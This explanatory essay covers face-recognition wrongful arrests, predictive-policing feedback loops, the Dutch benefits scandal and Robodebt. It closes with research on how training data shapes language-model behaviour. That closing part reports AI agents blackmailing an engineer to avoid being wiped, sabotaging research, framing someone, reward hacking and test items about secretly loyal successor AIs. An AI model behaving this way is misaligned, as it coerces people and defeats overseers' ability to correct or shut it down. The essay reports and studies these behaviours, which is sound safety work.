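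Suppose that one innocent person in a million would score 93 or more against a particular photo, and that the culprit certainly would. If the culprit is in a database of 10 million people, about 11 people will score that high, and each has roughly a 9% chance of being the culprit. Now suppose that one of five employees must have committed the crime, and only one of the five scores 93. The chance that any of the four innocent employees would score that high is about four in a million, so this person is almost certainly the culprit. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the police already had good evidence that the culprit was one of the five employees.

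Even a correct match only identifies the person in the picture. Police still have to show that this person committed the crime.

### Why lineups repeat the mistake

When a witness picks the same person as facial recognition software, this is weaker confirmation of the match than it seems. The software selected that person for looking like the culprit, but police usually choose the other photos in a lineup for looking like the suspect. An innocent lookalike is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup does.

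Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time and a close lookalike 70% of the time. Picking the suspect then multiplies the odds of guilt by 80/70, or about 1.1, so one of the 11 people in the earlier example goes from a 9% chance to about 10%. If police had found an innocent suspect some other way, a witness might pick him only one time in six, by guessing, so the same choice would multiply the odds by almost five. An officer who gives both identifications the same weight will greatly overrate the one from the lineup where an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike.

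Yu and Wessler, who work on technology at the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. In other cases, an officer simply compared the two photographs and thought they looked alike. This is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output rather than judge independently.

People can also lose track of where a match came from. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and sent back her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in two others only that she had been "recognized", so those officers did not know to discount it as a computer match.

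These cases cannot show how often police rely too heavily on a match. They became public because something went wrong, and nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or to wrongful ones that never became public.

### Rules compared with accuracy

Written warnings did not prevent these arrests. The report on Williams included one, and Jacksonville Beach's policy already described matches as "strictly investigative leads" when its officer sought a warrant for Dillon. Detroit's new rules go further by forbidding particular steps. They appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce the agreement for four years.

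| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule | Would a better model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Police may search only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion | No |
| The analyst used a dark, blurred still | Examiners must refuse unsuitable images | Somewhat |
| The analyst chose him from 486 results | A second examiner and a supervisor must both agree | Perhaps, by leaving him off the list |
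| The detective built a lineup on the match alone | Police need independent, reliable evidence before a photo lineup | No |
| The contractor had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup | No |
| The warrant relied on the match and the lineup | Police need further independent evidence for a warrant | No |

Detroit must also disclose flaws in the search image and audit earlier arrests that followed a face match, going back to 2017.

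A better model might have kept Williams off the list, and then none of the later mistakes would have affected him. But somebody else would have taken his place among the 243 candidates, and the same procedure could have led to that person's arrest. Most of the rules would protect anyone the software wrongly returned.

A more accurate model improves every search, but rules only work if officers follow them. Detroit had stopped using face recognition for non-violent thefts in September 2019, according to Williams's complaint, but it did not apply its new policies to earlier searches, so police arrested him four months later on an old match. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement that the department's policy after his arrest included three independent sign-offs. Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February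 2023 after another false match and another lineup.

There is reason to expect the rule requiring independent evidence to help more than extra approvals, because having more people approve the same weak evidence doesn't make it stronger. The ACLU's published list contains no later case from Detroit, but this is only weak support because wrongful arrests rarely become known.

### The case for using the tool

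Police have a reasonable case for searching. No detective could look through 49 million photographs, and King, though he testified for Williams, calls the technology a "very powerful tool" for generating leads in seconds or minutes. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that, given a clear enough picture, the best software finds the right person among 12 million in 99.9% of searches. That figure applies when the person is in the database, so police can't use it to predict what happens when the culprit is missing.

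A lead that is usually wrong can still be useful if checking it takes little effort and does no harm. If a search returns 11 people and one is the culprit, detectives might rule out most of the others by checking where they live and where they were that day, without contacting any of them. Police also consider eyewitness accounts and anonymous tips, even though these are often wrong.

The US Department of Justice recommends that police use facial recognition results only as a lead and never as the sole basis for an identification. Britain's Home Office says that trained operators, not the algorithm, will make the decisions in its new system. Detroit's police chief, James White, called the city's rules a model for other departments, according to Metro Times.

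One drawback of the rules is that Detroit police can no longer use a search to look for someone who steals watches. But in these three cases, police skipped checks that would have cost far less than the lawsuits: asking where Williams was, taking the word "regular" seriously and reading the documents in Killinger's wallet.

### When patrols create the data

The way people use a system can also change the data it learns from later. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Officers record some of the crimes they come across, so places with more patrols produce more records. If the software then learns from those records, it will forecast more crime in the same places, and departments will send more patrols there.

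Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on the city's police records to choose places to patrol on each day of 2011. They also used a national survey and population data to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use seemed to be spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods.

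The algorithm would have sent patrols to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols increased recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm's estimates increasingly favoured the neighbourhoods it had originally chosen.

This feedback makes arrests an even poorer proxy for crime, because each round of predictions adds to the unevenness of the records.

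### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol its district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but past patrols have left 60 records from A and 40 from B. If police assign the next 100 patrols in proportion to these records, they visit A about 60 times and B about 40 times. If half of all patrols find a crime, they add 30 records from A and 20 from B. The totals are now 90 and 60, so A still has 60% of the records. On average, A's share stays the same however many accurate records the police collect.

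Now suppose the districts start with 50 records each, but a patrol finds a crime 60% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, A would get two thirds of them. The table gives approximate averages.

| Total records | A's share of patrols | A's share with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 67% | 61% |
| 4,500 | 90% | 66% |
| 495,000 | 99% | 67% |

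More data at first brings A's share of patrols closer to two thirds, then pushes it far past. When A's share is *x*, new records from A and B arrive in the ratio 0.6*x* to 0.3(1 − *x*). At two thirds, this is 0.4 to 0.1, so 80% of new records come from A and its share keeps rising. The software counts the difference in crime twice, once in how often patrols find crime in each area and again in how often they are sent there.

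A department that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible might send every patrol to A. Its records would then make B look almost free of crime, and it would have little chance of noticing if crime rose there.

### Which corrections work

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some records. The police keep a new record from A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and a new record from B with a probability equal to A's share, *x*. The ratio of kept records from A to those from B is then 0.6*x*(1 − *x*) to 0.3(1 − *x*)*x*, which is 2 to 1 whatever *x* is. A's share therefore settles at two thirds. In the example with equal crime, the same correction would gradually bring the share from 60% down to 50%.

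Reweighting can make the same correction without discarding any records. Each crime that officers found in a district with a 20% chance of a patrol counts five times, and each one found in a district with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. This is a data fix, and it works because it uses information that the crime records lack about how likely police were to look in each place. Collecting more of the same records would not provide that information.

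Police could also assign some patrols at random and train the software only on what those patrols find, for the same reason that random checks would have helped Amsterdam. Neither this nor reweighting helps if officers are more likely to record behaviour they see in A than the same behaviour in B. Reweighting also fails if B gets no patrols, because there is no data from B to scale up.

Residents' crime reports depend less on where officers go than the crimes patrols discover. Ensign and colleagues found that adding these reports to the records weakens the feedback but does not remove it as long as the records also include crimes that patrols discovered. Residents who distrust the police may also report less, which would bias the records in another way.

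The simulations show what could happen but not how often it does. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where some patrols followed an algorithm and others followed maps drawn by police analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two groups. Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the randomised design makes this better evidence about real patrols than a simulation. However, the analysts also chose places using past crime records, so the trial cannot show that either method was free of the bias in those records.

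## What if the harm comes from the institution that deploys the system?

Better rules could prevent many wrongful arrests because nobody in Detroit meant to arrest the wrong man. Other harms come from rules and goals that an institution's leaders chose. In the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals, governments demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed little or nothing.

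The Dutch tax office used a model trained on past cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed calculation and had no training data, so the perfect-data test can apply only to the records used in the calculation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance. After the year ends, the tax office works out what each family was entitled to and reclaims any excess. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of errors. The model had learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring new applications without knowing why they had scored high.

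The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as a feature. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority called this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax office €2.75 million. Officials also acted on their own suspicions. In 2014, for example, they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used a childminding agency they suspected of fraud.

The repayment rule caused much of the harm. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family spent €12,000 on childcare and received €10,000 in benefit, but could prove only €11,400 of the spending. The family would have to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportional rule would reclaim only 5% of the benefit, or €500, because 5% of the spending was unproven.

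Parents could object and then go to court, but this rarely helped. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with the tax office that the law required full repayment. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax office, and the government resigned a month later.

Perfect data would have helped families who had made no mistake, since an accurate model would rarely have flagged them. It would not have helped the family in the example, whose records really were incomplete. Under this rule, a better model would have found more families like that one, and each would have received a bill for €10,000, so greater accuracy could have increased the harm.

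If officials had judged non-citizens' applications more harshly in the past, correcting those judgements could have removed part of the model's bias. But suppose that non-citizens really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. Accurate data would then have made nationality more useful for predicting mistakes, and a non-citizen with a flawless application would still have faced more checks than a citizen with the same application. Whether a government may treat people this way is a legal question that can't be settled by collecting more records.

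### Compensation in 2026

The repayments caused serious financial trouble and divorces, and some parents lost custody of their children. When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. Payments had passed €1.7 billion, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate.

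Almost every parent now has a first decision, but many are still waiting for later ones. Parents had filed 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and officials had dealt with 11,200 of them. Parents with larger losses can also claim extra damages, and the government wants every parent who qualifies to have an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The state may also owe money to the parents' children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

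The compensation scheme may also have gone badly wrong, even though it used no risk model. The government counted parents as victims if the tax office had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter, because they had no chance to respond. According to NL Times's summary of an investigation by the newspaper NRC, NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims, and that many had received such letters. At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

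The tax office had kept records of the letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. But NRC's sources say that successive state secretaries stopped staff from using them, partly for fear of seeming to treat parents unfairly again. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the government already had the data it needed and chose not to use it.

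### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. But employers reported pay to the tax office by the year. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records and picked out the 20,000 or so files a year that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. Staff then checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

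In 2015 the government approved a plan to review 866,857 discrepancies with as little staff involvement as possible. It was the main part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces the later official account in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system took the pay the employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt.

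A hypothetical worker earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the second half. The worker truthfully declares no income while on benefits. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
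| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| On benefits? | No | Yes |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | – | A$200 |

The worker owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600. It could also add a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to A$2,860.

The yearly total of A$13,000 is correct in this example, so checking it again would not help. Another worker might have earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden it all from the department. That worker would really owe the money but would have the same yearly total, so the total can't be used to tell the two workers apart.

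Averaging works only for people with steady pay, which people on benefits rarely have. Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax and welfare policy, reports that about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, in 2015–16, and 325,000 stopped. It also reports that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income.

### The burden of proof

Under the old process, staff had to establish that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the debt stood unless the person disproved it. Critics told LSJ, an Australian law magazine, that this reversed the burden of proof.

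Disproving a debt was hard. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the phone number of the team responsible, because the savings depended on people responding online. Some people went online and confirmed their yearly pay because the figure was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would average it and charge them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had reviewed, had a debt based on averaging.

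### What officials knew

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Trials then implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials, and went from a test on about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week.

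Within months, many news reports described people with false debts. A staff member told a journalist about errors in the system. According to a summary of those allegations, officers were not allowed to check its results against evidence that people or employers had already provided. Some of the people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that neither department responded to these deaths by reviewing the whole scheme.

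The bodies that should have stopped the scheme failed to do so. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and the Ombudsman's report concluded that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because an average could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using averages for everyone else.

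In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, said that averaged pay alone could not establish a debt, and ministers ended the practice that November. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Some of these people had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many.

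In 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred six people for investigation. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* concluded that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

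### What accurate earnings would have changed

For Robodebt, the result of the perfect-data test depends on which data are perfect.

| Part of the scheme | Perfect yearly totals | Perfect fortnightly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| False debts from averaging | Remain | Mostly disappear |
| Legal problem with averaging | Remains | Disappears, since nobody needs to average |
| People must disprove old debts | Remains | Remains, but far fewer debts are false |
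| 10% penalty without proof that the person broke the rules | Remains | Remains for people who made honest mistakes |
| Officials mislead ministers and the Ombudsman | Remains | Remains possible, with much less to hide |

Robodebt was therefore partly a data failure, and the false debts were mostly a data problem. But the department had legal powers to ask employers for the missing details, and its staff had been using them. Doing this for every case would have been too expensive. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, 866,857 reviews would have taken 43 years. An engineer who asked for fortnightly pay records would have been asking the department to give up much of the saving that had justified the scheme.

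Staff had already examined the files with the largest discrepancies from those years and had probably found most of the overpaid money. The extra reviews were therefore likely to find less, since most of the 866,857 cases were the ones that had looked least worth pursuing.

### Judging the organisation as well as the model

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which every part worked as designed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this work to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system, including the staff, incentives and procedures around a model. A model needs good scores for accuracy and fairness, but these scores cannot show that an organisation will use it safely.

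Kroll and colleagues list warning signs from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and Robodebt showed several of them. Officials were under pressure to deliver savings and launched in a hurry, and reports to the minister left out bad news. The system also relied on welfare recipients to catch its mistakes. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The usual example is the human driver of a self-driving car, but the term also describes someone charged with a false debt because they no longer have the 2011 payslip needed to disprove it.

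Most of this evidence comes from disasters that researchers chose after the fact. Many organisations rush and discourage bad news without causing a disaster, so these cases can't show how much each warning sign adds to the risk. The remedies are uncertain too. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that appointing a devil's advocate has little effect if others treat the dissent as a formality. Dissent can also fail because the dissenters lack authority, as when engineers repeatedly warned about launching Challenger in the cold but had no power to stop the launch.

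Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a more practical check. Before an institution widens its use of a system, reviewers ask five questions:

- Do its approvals and working procedures fit the system?
- Can it get suitable data?
- Can qualified staff review the outputs and overrule them?
- Can it pay to maintain the system after the pilot?
- Is the legal basis clear?

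Depending on the answers, the institution might stop, keep testing internally, run a limited pilot or go ahead. The check is meant to supplement tests of the model.

The framework draws on two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs. Its developers had an early model within two months, but getting access to more schools took over six months longer. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. Before wider use, reviewers required a plan for referring these children to qualified help and limits on who could see their scores. Both projects stalled before wide release, and neither is a case of harm, so they don't show how well such a review prevents harm.

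Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal are harder tests of a readiness review. An honest review would have stopped Robodebt at the question about its legal basis, but officials had already answered that question falsely in the proposal for ministers and could have done the same on a readiness form. In the Netherlands, even an honest reviewer might have approved the repayment rule, because the courts accepted it until 2019. The reviewer would also have had to ask what happens to a family the model flags correctly.

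An institution may give false answers about its own system, which is a reason to have outsiders examine it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and to give people a clear way to challenge decisions. Officials had misled the Ombudsman, who was also an outsider, so the commission proposed a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

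### Failures without algorithms

Institutions also fail without algorithms. Dutch officials stopped payments to an agency's customers without using a model, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before anyone built Smart Check. In 2015, Australian staff ran a version of Robodebt by hand, but they still relied on the employer's figures when people did not respond, so removing the computer would not have corrected the calculation.

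A better system could also have made fewer mistakes than people do. With fortnightly pay records, software could have compared every declaration with the worker's actual earnings, a tedious task that tired staff often get wrong. This is a good reason to improve models and data, and neither Kroll and colleagues' argument nor Legara and colleagues' framework contradicts it.

Fewer mistakes per decision can still mean more mistakes in total, because automation lowers the cost of each decision and lets an institution make many more of them. Suppose staff review 20,000 files a year and wrongly find a debt in 10% of them, which harms 2,000 people. An automated system that is wrong only 2% of the time but sends 20,000 letters a week, or 1.04 million a year, would produce 20,800 false debts. Its error rate is one-fifth of the staff's, but it harms about ten times as many people. To do no more harm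 than the staff, it would need an error rate below 0.2%. If managers limited the system to 20,000 reviews a year, it would produce only 400 false debts.

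## How far does changing the training data change a language model's behaviour?

The Dutch and Australian agencies had to work with the records that parents and employers had produced, but a company that builds a language model can write new training text, including text about how an AI should behave. Four studies from 2026 measured how much such text changes a model's behaviour. Some of the effects were very large, but they often shrank or vanished when later training favoured something else or when the test did not resemble the training text.

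### Three stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, chosen set of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but doesn't behave like an assistant until post-training. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on sample conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that OpenAI also used for GPT-4o.

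Adding documents to pretraining or midtraining is a data fix, because the target is still the next token.

A base model's training text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. If someone tells a base model that it is an AI assistant and that engineers are about to shut it down, it will continue the scene in ways those texts make likely. Researchers call these learned expectations the pretraining prior. Post-training changes the assistant's behaviour in the situations it covers, but in other situations the model may fall back on the prior.

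Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which text about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous. Some early evidence for this came from a January 2025 experiment listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The experiment used documents that discussed reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Training on these documents led to reward hacking even though they contained no demonstrations of it.

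### Adding stories about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For a second, the researchers removed most of the text about AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of these documents showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, while the other showed them behaving well and explained why they had decided against behaving badly.

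The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
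| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered text contained hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, so the model learned little about why the bad option was bad. Adding bad examples did less harm than the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment might suggest. They added six percentage points on the questions they matched and nothing on the others.

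All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25.

Post-training might have narrowed it further with better-targeted safety examples. The ones used mostly involved users asking for something toxic or dangerous, while the test questions were about AIs that deceive people or seek power.

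The documents can be added late in training. A model that got them only in the last 1% of its training had a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model that got about ten times as many throughout training. The method can therefore be tried on an existing base model with little extra training. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

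A reader of an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each question in the middle column of the table. The questions in the last column came from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the documents, and the rate still fell from 40% to 6%, which partly answers the objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and picking the better of two options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

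The findings about bad examples also changed between versions. In the first version, from December 2025, the model trained on bad examples was still worse than the ordinary model after post-training (60% compared with 46%). In the revised experiments, which used many more documents, it ended up better than the ordinary model. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

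### How Anthropic explained the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took drastic actions in fictional tests. One test involved an AI agent, a model that acts on its own with tools such as email. The agent received information that a company was about to wipe it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair.

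In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap that left Claude to fall back on its pretraining prior. They settled on the gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, and almost none involved tool use.

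In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail and the later training was unchanged. The models' behaviour also improved during reinforcement learning, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the misbehaviour.

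This is a good but inconclusive case. The stories show that new text can reduce blackmail, but a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. For example, a new threshold could have reduced Smart Check's excess investigations without changing its unrepresentative data.

### Reasons worked better than refusals

Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios like the ones in their misalignment tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This barely reduced misalignment. The table gives average misalignment rates over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

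| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss the AI's values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers generated the answers that discuss values with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to reason this way without a reminder. The AI always behaves well in both the second and third rows, so the large difference between them comes from how it explains itself.

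The advice data consists of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. The assistant itself is never under threat and never uses a tool. Training on this data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data from scenarios like the test.

Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its draft answers while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the topic of the conversations.

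The advice data is therefore an awkward example of a data fix. Someone had to write the constitution and decide that answers that followed it were better, and the model then learned to imitate different answers. This is at least as much like the new label in the hospital software as like the extra photographs of dark skin.

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a broader automated assessment that the training had not imitated. The advice data improved behaviour on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who trains on a test can no longer rely on that test to warn of misbehaviour elsewhere.

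### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that describe the constitution, along with stories about AIs that live up to it. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the starting models and tests were different.

About 12,000 of the stories showed AIs handling hard conversations calmly, setting boundaries and coping with self-criticism. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

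The models that had started with the documents still did better at the end of reinforcement learning. However, the researchers chose reinforcement learning tasks that target harmlessness, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents.

They don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating, and they say that a 0% rate on their tests doesn't guarantee safety. The models had not fully absorbed the constitution, because they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

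### The same stories in an OpenAI model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy of the base model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because that could have hidden the effect of the documents.

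The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The copies did not keep this order in conversation. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. On five of the tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

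The agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that invite cheating, also showed no consistent difference. Averaged over these tests, neither set of documents had a significant effect compared with no documents.

On the chat tests, training on either set of documents gave results as good as or better than training on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about misaligned AI, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. This explanation would also fit Tice and colleagues' revised result for bad examples, but neither group has tested it.

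The experiment shows that a large shift on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to what a model will do with a real task. Midtraining could still improve an agent, since the experiment tested only one set of documents in one amount, and a released model would also get safety training, which might have worked well with the documents.

### What 164 examples can undo

A model's behaviour can usually be explained in several ways, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an invented world in which they could tell. In it, AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages in one of two ways. Under the charter, the clerk picks the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Under the profit rule, the clerk picks the cheapest crew.

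The researchers midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, then gave the models ordinary training as assistants. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both rules lead to the same crew. In the test, the rules led to different crews, so a model's choice showed which rule it was following.

A second version of the experiment replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the rules gave different answers and the cheapest crew was correct. The table shows how often models chose the charter's crew. The control models were midtrained on unrelated text.

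| Model | Charter text | Charter model, no profit examples | Control, no profit examples | Charter model, 164 profit examples | Control, 164 profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million tokens | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 1 billion | 89% | not tested | 17% | not tested |

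When the examples left the choice open, the documents largely determined the model's behaviour. But with 164 contrary examples, the largest model followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%, and five times as much charter text raised that only to 17%.

The result is less strange than it seems, because the 164 examples, though only 2% of the fine-tuning data, were the only ones that gave evidence about which rule to follow. The other 8,028 fitted both rules. The 164 also had a strong effect on the control model, which went from 37% to 5%.

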